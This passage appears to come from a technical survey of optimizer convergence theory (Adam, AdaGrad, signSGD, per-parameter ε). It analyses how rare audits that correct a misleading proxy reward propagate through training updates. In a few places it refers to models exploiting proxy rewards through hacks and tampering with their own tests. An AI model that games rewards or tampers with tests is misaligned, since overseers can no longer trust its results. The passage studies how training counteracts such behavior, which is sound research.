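If h = 1, the condition 1 + h ≤ p requires p = 2, so the theorem excludes infinite variance under ordinary smoothness. This matters less than it seems to. If a smooth function's gradient stays below Γ everywhere, then

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ (2Γ)^(1−h)·(L·‖x − y‖)^h

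for every h between 0 and 1. The function is therefore also Hölder smooth for every smaller h, and the theorem covers infinite variance after all, at a slower rate. Audits at a fixed rate have finite variance and don't need this argument.

The schedule makes Adam more and more like SGD. Momentum disappears, and the memory of v grows so quickly that the denominator eventually stops changing. In the paper's experiments with h = 0.5, all the gradients after step 1,000 could never make up more than about a fifth of v. With each parameter's denominator nearly fixed, a late audit moves the parameter almost in proportion to the audited reward. This keeps the average direction right, but Adam can no longer adjust when gradients later change in size.

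The experiments used an artificial function of 500 variables, with ten values of h and ten tail indices. Nearly all of the 35 combinations of h and tail index with the smallest gradients after 4,000 steps, averaged over 20 runs, satisfied the theorem's condition. Adam also did worse as the tails became heavier, as the theorem predicts. But the function changed with h, so the comparison does not show that the condition is why some combinations did better. β1 was still about 0.81 at the end, far from the limit of zero.

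### What each paper is first to prove

Liu, Pang, and Oowada and Iiduka each claim a first result, and the claims are compatible because their scopes differ. Liu claims the first rate for Adam with bias correction and a separate denominator for each parameter, but with random step lengths, on objectives that need not be smooth. Pang claims the first result for the version with one shared denominator under heavy-tailed noise. Oowada and Iiduka claim the first rate for the expected squared gradient norm under heavy-tailed noise, although they note that Liu's result also gives a slower rate if the objective is Hölder smooth.

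The table gives the main results, with k for the current step and K for the length of the run.

| Theorem | Main assumptions | Schedule | Conclusion | Fit with audits at a fixed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Défossez and co-authors | Smooth objective, capped gradients | α = 1/√K, β2 = 1 − 1/K | Squared gradient norm falls as log K/√K | Fits, but the cap grows as 1/q |
| Wang and co-authors | Smooth objective, finite variance | α = 1/√K, β2 = 1 − 1/K | Listed rate of log K/K^(1/4) | Fits, with variance growing as 1/q |
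| Jin and co-authors | Smooth objective, noise may grow with the loss gap | α = 1/√k, β2 = 1 − 1/k | Squared gradient norm falls as log²K/√K | Fits the mixed scheme well |
| Dereich and colleagues | Strongly convex objective, bounded data | Fixed β1 and β2, α falls to 0 | Adam ends near the minimizer, within a distance that shrinks with 1 − β2 | Fits a fitted baseline, not a policy |
| Liu | p > 4/3, random step lengths | β1 = β2, rising toward 1 with K | Stationarity measure falls as K^(−2/13) at p = 2 | Noise fits, but trainers don't randomize step lengths |
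| Pang | p > 4/3, shared denominator, random step lengths | β1 ≤ β2, both nearer 1 for stricter targets | About η^(−13/2) steps at p = 2 | Noise fits, but the optimizer is not standard |
| Pang, with limited step length | p > 1, otherwise the same | As above | About η^(−7/2) steps at p = 2 | As above, with the total number of audits constant |
| Oowada and Iiduka | Hölder smooth objective, 1 + h ≤ p | β1 falls to 0, β2 rises to 1 | Squared gradient norm falls as roughly K^(−1/3) at p = 2 and h = 1 | Fits with p = 2 |

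### Schedules in theory and fixed values in practice

Language-model developers rarely report schedules like these. Dereich and colleagues collected published pretraining settings, and most of those that disclose the decay rates use a single pair, β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.95. The learning rate usually ends at 1/10 to 1/100 of its peak. For a pretraining run of 100,000 steps, the rule β2 = 1 − 1/K would give 0.99999.

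Short reinforcement learning runs come closer to the theory. At 1,000 steps, the rule gives β2 = 0.999, which is Adam's default and the value Li and colleagues used for Countdown-Code. Carrying over 0.95 from pretraining makes v's memory 50 times shorter than it would be under the rule.

The parameters that the theorems describe also may not be the ones a trainer keeps. Oowada and Iiduka bound the smallest expected gradient over all steps so far, but the trainer doesn't know which step that was. Liu and Pang bound the gradient near a running average of the parameters, taken at a random step. The result in the table by Dereich and colleagues does bound the error at a specific step, but only for strongly convex problems.

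For a fixed β2, the alignment condition is more useful than any of the finished rates. With β1 = 0 and v near its average, Adam moves a parameter in the right direction on average whenever its true gradient is larger than

0.3·√(E[r²·s²]/N)

With 64 outputs per batch, an audit rate of 0.1% and β2 = 0.999, this threshold is about 4% of the typical size of r·s for a single output. At an audit rate of 0.01% it rises to about 12%, though this figure is rough because v varies so much at that rate. Below the threshold, Adam may still move in the right direction, depending on how skewed the audited rewards are.

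## How remembered spikes slow progress, and what normalization gains

Training can move in the right direction on average and still be too slow to get far before the run ends. The convergence theorems support using a long memory in v because it helps keep the average step pointing the right way, but a long memory also keeps each spike in the denominator for longer, so later steps are smaller. How much this matters depends on whether the spikes or the ordinary gradients point the right way.

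### A problem with one spike per memory length

Kim isolates the slowdown in a problem with one parameter and a constant true gradient μ > 0. At each step the optimizer receives μ plus noise that takes one of two values:

- −σ·√(β2/(1 − β2)) with probability 1 − β2, a spike against the true direction
- +σ·√((1 − β2)/β2) the rest of the time, a small push in the true direction

The noise has mean zero and variance σ² for every β2. N, the average number of spikes within v's memory, is 1. With β2 = 0.999, the noise is −31.6σ at one step in 1,000 on average and +0.032σ at the others. Each spike's square enters v with a weight of 0.001, adding about σ². The denominator then stays near σ until the next spike, while the ordinary gradients are only a few hundredths of σ.

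Kim proves that if β1 = 0 and μ is at most σ/√M2, where M2 is the memory length, then after start-up Adam's average step moves at most 12α/√M2 in the true direction. For β2 = 0.999, this limit is 0.38α. The actual movement in that direction is about 0.08α when μ = 0.025σ.

The proof sorts the steps by the age of the latest spike:

1. The latest spike came exactly k steps ago with probability (1 − β2)·β2^k.
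2. Its square still contributes at least about σ²·β2^k/4 to v, so √v is at least about (σ/2)·β2^(k/2).
3. The numerator m never exceeds an ordinary gradient, which is about μ + σ/√M2. The useful part is therefore at most about 2·β2^(−k/2)·(μ/σ + 1/√M2), in units of α.
4. Averaging β2^(−k/2) over the age of the spike gives at most 2, because an old spike allows a longer step but is also less likely to be the latest one.

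The result is at most 4·(μ/σ + 1/√M2), or 8/√M2 when μ is at its largest allowed value. The theorem's constant of 12 also covers short memories, down to β2 = 0.5.

Before the first spike, v contains only ordinary gradients and Adam moves at full speed. Kim shows that this start-up period adds at most 2·M2 full steps of useful movement. The bound on later steps also holds with bias correction, and a similar bound holds when β1 = β2.

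### A lower bound, and how far it reaches

To turn short steps into a slow run, Kim places the parameter on a long slope that ends in a flat bottom. The gradient on the slope is 1/√M2 and the bottom is about √M2 away, so the loss starts 1 above its minimum. The noise scale and the smoothness constant are also 1. Suppose the run has K steps, with K at least M2^1.5, and the learning rate never exceeds M2/(64K). Then Adam has at least an even chance of spending the whole run on the slope, and the average size of the true gradient is at least

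1/(2·√M2)

The comparison method is signSGD, or memoryless Adam. Nearly every gradient sign is correct in this problem, so signSGD moves toward the minimum at almost full speed. With a constant learning rate at the limit and a large enough M2, its average gradient is at most 320/M2.

Because of the constants, the bound for signSGD is lower than the bound for Adam only when M2 exceeds about 410,000, which requires a run of more than 260 million steps. At Adam's default β2 of 0.999, the learning-rate limit allows signSGD to travel at most 15.6 in total, but the bottom is 31.6 away, so neither method reaches it. The theorem shows how the slowdown grows with the memory length, but it does not establish a gap between the two methods at commonly used values of β2.

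The result also depends on the limit on the learning rate. A trainer could offset short steps by raising the learning rate α, but all parameters usually share it, so those without gradient spikes would take steps that are too long.

Kim's noise also changes with β2, with spikes becoming rarer and larger as the memory gets longer. The factor 1/√M2 therefore doesn't predict the effect of raising β2 on a fixed problem.

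### When the spikes carry the information

Kim's comparison favors signSGD because the frequent small gradients point the right way and the spikes oppose them. It loses this advantage in a mixed audit scheme where the proxy rewards hacks, because the frequent gradients then point the wrong way and the spikes correct them.

Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problem*, prove a general version of this reversal. Suppose the true gradient is μ > 0, but the optimizer receives −aμ most of the time and a large positive gradient with probability q. For the average to equal μ, the large gradient must be

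μ·(1 + (1 − q)·a)/q

If q is below one half, the sign step moves the wrong way on average, however large the rare gradient is. With a = 1, μ = 1 and q = 1%, the two gradients are −1 and +199, as in the earlier example of a wrong proxy with a 1% audit rate. Yu and colleagues describe the result as a warning about arbitrary unbiased noise, not about practical AdamW, but rare audits of a bad proxy normally produce this kind of noise.

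Sign-based methods can avoid the problem by averaging gradients before taking the sign. In this example, the noise in m falls below the true gradient only when m's memory exceeds about 200 steps, compared with the usual 10. Because 200 steps include two audits on average, reliable signs would need a memory several times longer.

### The open problem for AdamW

The main question in the paper by Yu and colleagues is whether AdamW can match sign-based methods when the noise is heavy-tailed. With tail index p, sign-based methods reduce the average ℓ1 norm of the gradient over K steps at the rate

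K^(−(p−1)/(3p−2))

This rate is K^(−1/4) at p = 2 and K^(−1/5) at p = 1.5, and no method can guarantee a better exponent across the whole problem class. Whether AdamW has the same guarantee matters in practice because Muon and Lion (which steps by the sign of a momentum average) have outperformed AdamW in many language-model experiments. If AdamW does have it, this theory cannot explain their advantage.

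At p = 2, the theorem by Huan Li, Dong and Lin already gives AdamW the rate K^(−1/4). When p is below 2, the average of g² may be infinite. Proofs for finite variance compare v with this average, so they no longer work.

Yu and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for β1 = β2 and no weight decay. For parameter i, let a_i be the length of its normalized step, |m_i|/(√v_i + ε). They show that the average of

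Σ a_i·|∇_i f|

falls at the target rate. For a sign method every a_i is 1, so this sum is the ordinary ℓ1 norm. For Adam, a parameter with a large true gradient can have a tiny a_i because of a past spike, and it then contributes almost nothing to the sum. The weighted sum can therefore be small while the model is still far from a stationary point.

The paper also constructs a problem where this happens. As in Kim's problem, the parameter starts on a long slope and the spikes oppose the true gradient. They arrive somewhat more often than once per memory length, so v nearly always contains one. The construction requires p below 2. If p = 1.5 and both memories grow as K^0.6, the scale that suits the weighted proof, then with a suitable slope and learning rate the average gradient stays around K^(−0.2), ignoring constants and logarithms. The target rate for the same problem, on the same basis,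 is K^(−0.28). At a million steps the two differ by a factor of three. The construction covers only particular schedules, so it does not rule out a better choice of settings.

### Later answers, and the role of ε

Neither Pang nor Oowada and Iiduka settle the question, because Pang uses a relaxed form of stationarity and Oowada and Iiduka let β1 fall to zero. The closest answer comes from Kim and Fan (2026), in *Coordinatewise Epsilon for Adam under Heavy-Tailed Noise*. They prove that Adam reaches the target rate for every p above 1 and up to 2 if m and v have memories of similar length and each parameter has its own ε. Their choice is

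ε_i = M2^((2−p)/(2p)) · max(σ_i, (L_i/L)·Σ)

where σ_i and L_i are the noise scale and curvature bound of parameter i, and Σ and L are their sums over all parameters.

At p = 2, this ε is at least the noise scale σ_i, so the denominator cannot fall below σ_i between audits. The noise scale was about 10 in the earlier example with a 1% audit rate, whereas common ε settings for language models are 10⁻⁵ or less. If ε equals σ_i and the true gradient is small, the average denominator lies between σ_i and about 2σ_i. Adam then behaves much like SGD with momentum and a separate learning rate for each parameter. The guarantee thus comes from making Adam less adaptive over time.

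For a single ε shared by all parameters, Kim and Fan prove a lower bound of order K^(−(p−1)/(2p)) when p is below 2. At p = 1.5 this is K^(−1/6), slower than the target of K^(−1/5). The bound holds for any learning rates, decay rates and shared ε, even if the trainer adjusts them during the run in response to past gradients. The hard problem has more parameters for longer runs, about 200 for a million steps at p = 1.5.

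One parameter in this construction resembles an extreme audit scheme, with a small gradient in the wrong direction at almost every step and a huge correction with probability 1/(8K). At least seven runs in eight contain no correction. The other parameters come in pairs, and the two gradients in each pair are about as large as the first parameter's but have opposite signs. They nearly cancel, so the pairs make only slow progress. In a run without a correction, the first parameter moves far enough in the wrong direction to undo all of that progress, whatever the value of the shared ε. A separate ε for the first parameter, matched to its noise including the rare correction, would keep its steps short.

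A shared ε is enough when no parameter's noise or curvature is far above the average. The gap between the two rates also closes as p approaches 2, so this obstacle does not apply to audits at a fixed rate, which have finite variance. That variance still grows as audits become rarer. Oowada and Iiduka describe the same pattern in ordinary training, where the variance from sampling a fixed dataset is always finite but can grow without limit as the dataset grows. Kim and Fan leave out weight decay and noise that grows with the gradient, so the full question for AdamW remains open.

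If v's memory is √K steps long, Kim's lower bound is K^(−1/4)/2, which has the same order as the best general guarantee under finite variance. No method can beat that rate in general, but signSGD does on Kim's problem because nearly all the signs happen to be correct.

### What normalization gains in the worst runs

Adam's normalization has a proven advantage in the few runs that go badly wrong, which averages over many runs can hide. *Why Adam Can Beat SGD* (Jin, Liang and Zou, 2026) compares the two optimizers under the standard assumptions that the loss has a lower bound, its gradient changes smoothly, and the gradient estimates are unbiased with bounded variance. For a run of K steps, it sets β2 = 1 − 1/K and α = η/√K, where η depends on the problem.

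Let δ be the share of runs that may violate the guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, Adam's average squared gradient norm over the run is at most of order

1/√(δ·K)

apart from logarithms. For SGD with any constant learning rate, there is a problem satisfying the same assumptions on which, with probability at least δ, the corresponding average is at least of order

1/(δ·√K)

Tightening the guarantee from 99 runs in 100 to 9,999 in 10,000 multiplies Adam's bound by 10 and SGD's by 100. Earlier bounds for Adam under similar assumptions made it look worse than SGD because they grew as δ^(−3/2) or δ^(−2), where δ is the probability that the guarantee fails.

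The proof depends on the sum of the squared steps over the run. Under SGD, a gradient of size G adds α²·G² = η²·G²/K to this sum. Under Adam with β1 = 0, its own step adds at most η², because Adam first adds at least G²/K to v and then divides the gradient by √v. In a run of 1,000 steps, a gradient of 100 adds 10η² under SGD and a gradient of 1,000 adds 1,000η², while under Adam each adds at most η². Over the whole run, Adam's sum grows only logarithmically with the total squared gradient. This holds for any sequence of gradients, so it requires no assumption about the noise.

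Part of this gain disappears in the final result. Jin and colleagues first bound a weighted sum of squared true gradients, where each parameter's weight is its effective learning rate, α/(√v + ε). That bound grows only as the sixth power of log(1/δ), but removing the weights introduces the factor 1/√δ. Bounded variance allows the average squared gradient to be about 1/δ times its usual size in a fraction δ of runs. In those runs, √v may be 1/√δ times its usual size and the steps correspondingly shorter, so Adam limits the damage from the spike but then makes slower progress. Yu and colleagues face the same obstacle when they try to remove the weights a_i.

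The theorem allows β1 = 0, so momentum is not the source of the advantage. A learning-rate schedule fixed in advance does not remove SGD's disadvantage, because it cannot shorten the step on which a spike arrives. The comparison does not cover versions of SGD that react to gradient size, such as SGD with clipping. The problem that is hard for SGD can also depend on K and δ, so the theorem does not imply that Adam does better on every problem. Jin and colleagues note that a fixed β2 would leave a bias term in the bound. In their theorem, Adam's memory is as long as the run, which is outside the range of Kim's lower bound, so the two results don't conflict.

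With audits, this protection matters most when corrections are so rare that most runs never contain one. Suppose a run has 64 audits and one audit in 10,000 finds a catastrophic failure with an enormous penalty. Only about 0.6% of runs would include such a finding, but under SGD it could move the parameters far from a good setting. Adam limits the movement, but the same normalization discards most of the information about how severe the failure was.

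### The memory trade-off on one problem

A version of Kim's problem that stays the same for every value of β2 allows a direct comparison of memory lengths. The true gradient is 0.025σ, and a spike of about 31.6σ arrives once in 1,000 steps on average. The first row of the table uses Kim's noise. The second reverses the noise, so that the spikes point the right way and the ordinary gradients, at −0.007σ, point slightly the wrong way, as they do with a misleading proxy. The table shows average movement per step, positive in the right direction, with β1 = 0 and a negligible ε. SGD's learning rate is α/σ, which puts its steps on a comparable scale.

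| | signSGD | Adam, β2 = 0.99 | Adam, β2 = 0.999 | Adam, β2 = 0.9999 | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes oppose the true gradient | 0.998α | 0.52α | 0.057α | 0.027α | 0.025α |
| Spikes point the right way | −0.998α | −0.34α | 0.014α | 0.024α | 0.025α |
| Immediate movement from one spike | 1α | 10α | 23α | 31α | 32α |

A short memory distorts the average step in both rows. In the first row the distortion helps, because it suppresses spikes that point the wrong way. Even at β2 = 0.999, where spikes slow Adam considerably, Adam moves about twice as fast as SGD. In the second row the same distortion sends Adam in the wrong direction at β2 = 0.99 and cuts its speed to about half of SGD's at 0.999. A trainer who runs audits because the proxy may be wrong should plan for the second row.

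With β2 = 0.9999, Adam moves at nearly the same average speed as SGD in both rows, but if the spikes stop, for example because training has removed the hacks that caused them, the long memory causes a delay that SGD doesn't have. In the first row, v must then fall from about σ² to the square of an ordinary gradient, which takes about 5.7 memory lengths, or roughly 5,700 steps with β2 = 0.999 and 57,000 with β2 = 0.9999.

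SGD keeps the correct average in both rows but applies every spike at full size. The standard deviation of its step is 40 times the average step, so its progress exceeds its accumulated random movement only after about 1,600 steps. Lowering the learning rate reduces the random movement from each spike and the average progress per step by the same factor.

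## Rare signals on quiet and on busy parameters

Adam keeps a separate v for each parameter, so the same audit can move one parameter much further than another, even when the first parameter's gradient is smaller. The difference depends on how much gradient each parameter receives between audits.

A busy parameter receives routine gradients of typical size s at most steps, and these keep v high. As a result, an audit gradient G that is not far above s moves the parameter only about (G/s)·α in total. If the routine gradients were ten times larger, the same audit would move the parameter a tenth as far.

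A quiet parameter receives gradients only from audits, and its v decays between them. An audit that comes long after the previous one therefore moves the parameter by the full 31.8α, however small the audit's gradient G is (with β1 = 0.9, β2 = 0.999 and a negligible ε).

### One audit, two parameters

Suppose routine gradients at parameter A have typical size 1 and average to zero, while at parameter B they are always zero. Each audit produces a gradient of 10 at A and 0.1 at B. Only audits contribute to the average gradient, so the true gradient is 100 times larger at A than at B. The table shows how far one isolated audit moves each parameter in total.

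| | A (busy) | B (quiet) |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 10α | 0.1α |
| Adam, β2 = 0.999 | 9.5α | 31.8α |
| Adam, β2 = 0.99 | 7.2α | 10.5α |
| Adam, β2 = 0.95 | 5α | 5.8α |

With Adam at β2 = 0.999, B accounts for 77% of the combined movement of A and B but only 3% of the intended effect, because B has little influence on the audited output. Multiplying each parameter's movement by its audit gradient gives a first-order effect on the audited objective of 95α from A and 3.2α from B. B's movement may matter more for other outputs that depend on it, and no routine gradient pulls B back afterward.

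The imbalance shrinks when audits are frequent. If 6.2% of steps contain an audit and every audit reaches both parameters, each audit moves A by about 3.7α and B by about 4α.

However, not every audit reaches every parameter, so N, the number of audited steps within v's memory, also differs between parameters. In the earlier example with nine rewards of +1 for every −10, N = 62 was just enough for the average step to have the right sign. If only one audit in ten reaches a parameter, its N is about 6, and it moves the wrong way even though the run as a whole seems to have enough audits.

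### The case for larger steps on rare features

Adaptive methods originally amplified rare signals on purpose. In 2011 John Duchi, Elad Hazan and Yoram Singer introduced AdaGrad, which divides each parameter's step by the square root of the sum of its past squared gradients. They did this because a rare feature, such as an unusual word in a document, can be highly informative when it appears. With a single learning rate suited to common features, a model would learn too little from it.

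Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues tested a modern version of this argument in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024). A language model predicts the next word from a large vocabulary, so each word is a class. A few words are very common, but the many rare ones together make up a large share of the text. They trained GPT2-Small on Wikipedia text and sorted the words by frequency into groups that each covered about 10% of the data. Adam made progress on every group, while SGD made little or no progress on the rarest ones.

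They then created the same imbalance in image data, where SGD and Adam usually perform about equally well. They started with the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, which has ten classes of about 5,000 images each, and added about 10,000 new classes of five images each. The new images were copies of existing ones with a barcode in the corner. Both optimizers had driven the loss to zero on the original data. On the new data, Adam learned both the common and the rare classes, but gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare ones, which made up half of the images. A larger image network showed a similar gap when class frequencies followed the pattern of word frequencies, but not when all classes were equally common.

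A simple loss shows why this happens. Suppose class k has frequency π_k and its own parameter w_k, and the total loss is the sum of π_k·w_k²/2. After t steps of gradient descent,

w_k(t) = (1 − α·π_k)^t · w_k(0)

Let π_k be the frequency of class k, with class 1 the most common. At a learning rate of 1/π_1, class 1 reaches its minimum in one step, but a class 1,000 times rarer needs about 2,300 steps to cover 90% of the distance. A much higher learning rate would make class 1 unstable. The sign of the gradient doesn't depend on π_k, so sign-based steps are the same size for every class. For a simple classification problem in continuous time, Kunstner and colleagues prove that the loss of class k falls as 1/(π_k·t) under gradient descent, but exponentially under sign descent, at a rate that doesn't depend on π_k.

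This argument concerns small gradients rather than occasional ones. The gap also appeared when every step used the entire dataset, so that each rare class contributed a small, reliable gradient each time. An isolated audit, by contrast, provides a single verdict that may not be typical, and Adam still makes a full-sized update in response.

In audited training, rarity alone is also no reason to take a larger step. A larger step is safe for a rare word because the word's small weight in the loss shrinks both its gradient and its curvature. A low audit rate doesn't shrink the gradient or curvature of the expected objective, because the factor 1/q already makes up for the missing audits.

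### Batch size and the rare-word gap

Later experiments showed that class imbalance alone does not explain Adam's advantage. Srećković and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter language model on 1.3 billion tokens (words or parts of words), tuning the learning rate and momentum for both SGD and Adam. With batches of 1,024 sequences, SGD did worse than Adam in every frequency group, especially on rare tokens. With batches of 64, SGD matched Adam and the extra difficulty with rare tokens disappeared, even though the token frequencies were about the same. SGD outperformed Adam in a run with a billion-parameter model and batches of 16, but Adam's β2 was fixed at 0.95, which may have hurt its performance.

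They explain the pattern with a theorem about sign-based steps, which they use as a stand-in for Adam. When noise dominates, the average length of these steps also grows as the square root of the batch size. For a fixed number of tokens, larger batches mean fewer steps, and only the sign-based method compensates by making more progress per step. Rare audits leave few informative outputs in each batch, so audited training may be closer to the small-batch setting, where Adam's advantage disappeared.

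### Rare words and general behavior

A word's input embedding, the list of parameters that represents the word, receives a gradient only when the word is in the batch, so these parameters are quiet in almost the strict sense.

The word's output row, the parameters that determine its predicted probability, is slightly busier. Under the usual softmax loss, tokens where another word is correct also contribute to the row's gradient, in proportion to the probability the model gives the rare word there. Suppose the vocabulary has 32,000 words, the batch has 2,048 tokens and the model still gives every word equal probability. One appearance of the word then produces a gradient at least about 16 times the background gradient from all the other tokens combined. As the model learns that the word is rare, the background shrinks and the row becomes quieter.

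An audit of general behavior, such as whether the model tampers with its own tests, probably acts on different parameters. The weights that govern such behavior are likely to take part in most outputs, so in a mixed scheme they would be busy, receiving proxy gradients at nearly every step. The size of those gradients would limit how far an audit moves the weights. In a pure scheme, which has no other training term, all parameters are quiet between audits. The split between quiet and busy parameters in the mixed scheme is a conjecture, which trainers could check by recording audit and proxy gradients separately for each parameter.

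### When ε takes over

A quiet parameter does not respond equally to arbitrarily small gradients, because Adam adds ε to the denominator. After an isolated audit, step k has length

α · (1 − β1)·β1^k·G / (√(1 − β2)·β2^(k/2)·G + ε)

With G = 10⁻⁷, ε = 10⁻⁸ and β2 = 0.999, the numerator of the first step is 10⁻⁸ and √v is about 0.32 × 10⁻⁸. The step is therefore α/(0.32 + 1), or 0.76α, compared with 3.16α if ε were zero. Other values of G give the following results with the same ε and β2.

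| Audit gradient G | First step | Total movement | Upper limit, α·G/ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 3.07α | 30.8α | 1,000α |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2.40α | 24.1α | 100α |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.76α | 7.6α | 10α |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.097α | 0.97α | 1α |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.010α | 0.10α | 0.1α |

The upper limit, which Kim and Fan use in one of their proofs, holds because the denominator is never below ε. Small gradients produce movement close to this limit, so the movement is again proportional to G. The switch to proportional movement happens when G is near ε times the square root of the memory length, or about 3 × 10⁻⁷ here. With Llama 2's larger ε of 10⁻⁵, a gradient of 10⁻⁷ could move the parameter at most 0.01α.

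The scale of the audited reward matters again in this range. Suppose the audit rate is 1% and G = 10⁻⁷ already includes the factor of 100. Leaving out that factor would reduce G to 10⁻⁹ and the movement from 7.6α to 0.10α. If ε were negligible, the movement would barely change.

Proportional movement also restores the right direction in the +1 and −10 example. If a +1 produces a gradient of 10⁻⁹, nine of them move the parameter up by about 0.90α in total, and one −10 moves it down by 0.97α. With ε = 0, the parameter would instead move up by a net 254α. A large ε therefore keeps a quiet parameter from moving in the wrong direction on average, but only by making it learn very slowly.

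Some parameters in ordinary training are already in this range. In *The Hidden Ratio in Adam*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured √v throughout a small language model with four transformer blocks, the layers between the input embeddings and the output rows. At ε = 10⁻⁸, √v was no larger than ε for 9% to 21% of the parameters in the embeddings and output rows, but for at most 0.001% in the blocks. At ε = 10⁻⁶, the share in the embeddings and output rows was 38% to 71%. Longer memories lowered these shares, as expected if v decays between a word's appearances. The measurements show where quiet parameters are, but because the model had no audits, they don't show which parameters an audit would reach.

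### Why fixed gradients give the wrong total

The calculations above hold each gradient fixed, but changing ε changes a parameter's path and therefore its later gradients. Kyo (2026), in *Replaying the Same Gradients at a Different ε*, measured this effect in a small transformer, on the output row for a token that occurs four times in the training text. Kyo recorded the row's gradients in a run with ε = 10⁻⁸, calculated how far they would have moved the row with ε = 10⁻⁴, and compared the result with real runs at ε = 10⁻⁴.

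In the first three pairs of runs with the main output layer, the row moved 8.9 to 11.4 times as far as the calculation predicted. With an ordinary softmax, it moved 5.0 to 7.7 times as far. At ε = 10⁻⁵, tested only with the main output layer, the prediction was off by a factor of three to four, just inside the tolerance Kyo had set in advance. The row also moved farther than predicted when Kyo reduced its learning rate instead of raising its ε.

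One likely reason is that a row that has moved less is still further from where it should be, so later gradients keep pushing it the same way. Kyo found some support for this by simulating a copy of the row whose gradients depended on its own position. The copy almost exactly matched the runs with a lower learning rate, but not those with a higher ε for every parameter.

Kyo's paper covers only one row in one family of models, and that row was not completely quiet because predictions of other words also affected it. But the same feedback probably applies to audits. If a large ε weakens the response to a failed audit, the failure remains common, and later audits penalize it again. Over a whole run, ε may therefore slow learning less than the table for isolated audits suggests.

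### A separate ε for each parameter

A single ε large enough to steady a busy parameter can almost freeze a quiet one. Kim and Fan's rule avoids this by giving each parameter its own ε. With finite variance, that ε is the larger of two values. The first is the parameter's noise scale, which limits the effect of noise in m. The second is the total noise scale multiplied by the parameter's share of the total curvature, which keeps steps short where the gradient changes quickly, so m does not go out of date.

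To apply the rule to the two-parameter example, suppose an audit arrives once every 10,000 steps on average. The noise scale is then about 1 at A and 0.001 at B. The table uses β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999 for comparison, although the theorem requires m and v to have memories of similar length.

| Choice of ε | Movement of A per audit | Movement of B per audit |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 9.5α | 31.8α |
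| Shared, ε = 1 | 4.9α | 0.1α |
| Separate, equal curvature | 4.9α | 0.2α |
| Separate, curvature 1,000 times lower at B | 4.9α | 24α |

The rule lets B move far only when the loss is nearly flat in B's direction. Rare words meet this condition because their low frequency reduces both the curvature and the gradient. A parameter that is quiet only because few audits reach it may not meet the condition, in which case the rule keeps its steps small.

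Kim and Fan also show that a shared ε can reach the same rate for a model of fixed size, but their bound then grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so it is uninformative for a language model with billions of them. This factor would disappear if noise and curvature were spread evenly across parameters, which is unlikely when some parameters are busy and others quiet.

Using the separate values would require estimating each parameter's noise scale and curvature. Rare audits make the noise scale especially hard to estimate, because a quiet parameter may have received only a few gradients by the time the trainer needs the value. Kim and Fan's paper is purely theoretical and does not test whether rough estimates would be good enough.

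## How other adaptive optimizers treat a rare large gradient

A separate ε for each parameter sets a minimum for Adam's denominator but doesn't change the rest of the update. Other optimizers compute the denominator differently or don't use one. We can compare them on the same spike as before, where routine gradients have size s, v has settled near s², and a gradient of G = 100s arrives. β1 is 0.9 and β2 is 0.999 unless stated otherwise. SGD would move the parameter 100α, in proportion to the spike. Adam moves it 30.3α and then loses routine progress equal to about 1,540 ordinary steps.

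### AdaGrad

AdaGrad adds up squared gradients instead of averaging them:

v ← v + g²

θ ← θ − α·g/(√v + ε)

AdaGrad divides each gradient by √v, where v is the sum of all squared gradients so far. After t routine gradients of size s, v equals t·s², so an ordinary step has length α/√t and keeps shrinking even without spikes. A spike of size 100s at step 1,000 adds 10,000s² to the 1,000s² already in v. This raises √v 3.3-fold, and the spike moves the parameter about 30 times as far as the ordinary step before it. Adam with β2 = 0.999 responds almost identically to this spike, because it averages squared gradients over roughly the last 1,000 steps. At step 100,000, the same spike would raise AdaGrad's √v by only 5% and move the parameter 95 times as far as an ordinary step.

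The spike's square stays in AdaGrad's sum of squared gradients permanently, so the steps never return to their earlier length. The spike matters less over time because routine gradients keep adding to the sum. From about step 42,600 onward, the steps are within 10% of what they would have been without the spike. In the first 10,000 steps after the spike, AdaGrad loses progress worth about 2,100 ordinary steps. Without the spike, it would have made progress worth only about 4,600 ordinary steps in that time.

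AdaGrad's v includes every audit so far, so N (the number of audited steps within v's memory) grows throughout the run. In the example with nine rewards of +1 for every −10, Adam's average step had the right sign only when N was above about 45. AdaGrad therefore moves the wrong way on average until about the 45th audited step. With 64 outputs per batch and an audit rate of 0.1%, that takes about 730 steps, and AdaGrad's steps are longest during this period.

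Liu (2026), in *Can Adaptive Gradient Methods Converge under Heavy-Tailed Noise?*, gives the first convergence rate for unmodified AdaGrad under heavy-tailed noise. For a smooth objective and a run of K steps, the average ℓ1 norm of the gradient falls as

K^(−(3p−4)/(4p))

apart from logarithms, where p is the tail index. The trainer doesn't need to know p. At p = 2 the rate is K^(−1/4), the same as for SGD. At p = 1.5 it is K^(−1/12), so halving the bound takes 4,096 times as many steps, compared with 32 times at the best possible rate. At p = 4/3 the guarantee disappears. A lower bound in the same paper suggests that AdaGrad cannot generally reach the best possible rate.

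The current gradient also appears in the denominator that scales it, which complicates the proof. Liu replaces v with a stand-in built from earlier gradients, the true gradient and a constant, none of which depend on the current noise. In earlier proofs, that constant is the noise scale σ. Liu leaves it free until the end of the proof, then chooses the value that gives the best rate.

Audits have finite variance, so the most useful case is p = 2. The slowest-shrinking term in the bound is then proportional to σ/K^(1/4). Since σ grows as 1/√q, the number of steps needed for the same guarantee grows as 1/q². Cutting the audit rate by a factor of 100 would therefore require 10,000 times as many steps and 100 times as many audits in total.

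If the objective is bounded above and below, AdaGrad-Norm has a better rate of K^(−(p−1)/(2p)) for every p above 1. An average reward meets this condition whenever the true rewards are bounded. However, AdaGrad-Norm uses one shared sum to scale the updates of all parameters, so a gradient spike in one parameter slows all of them.

AdaGrad fell out of favor for a different reason. Reddi and colleagues note that its learning rate decays too fast when gradients are dense and the loss is non-convex. To prevent this, Adam and its predecessor RMSprop (Adam without momentum) replaced AdaGrad's sum of squared gradients with a moving average.

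### AdaMax and AMSGrad

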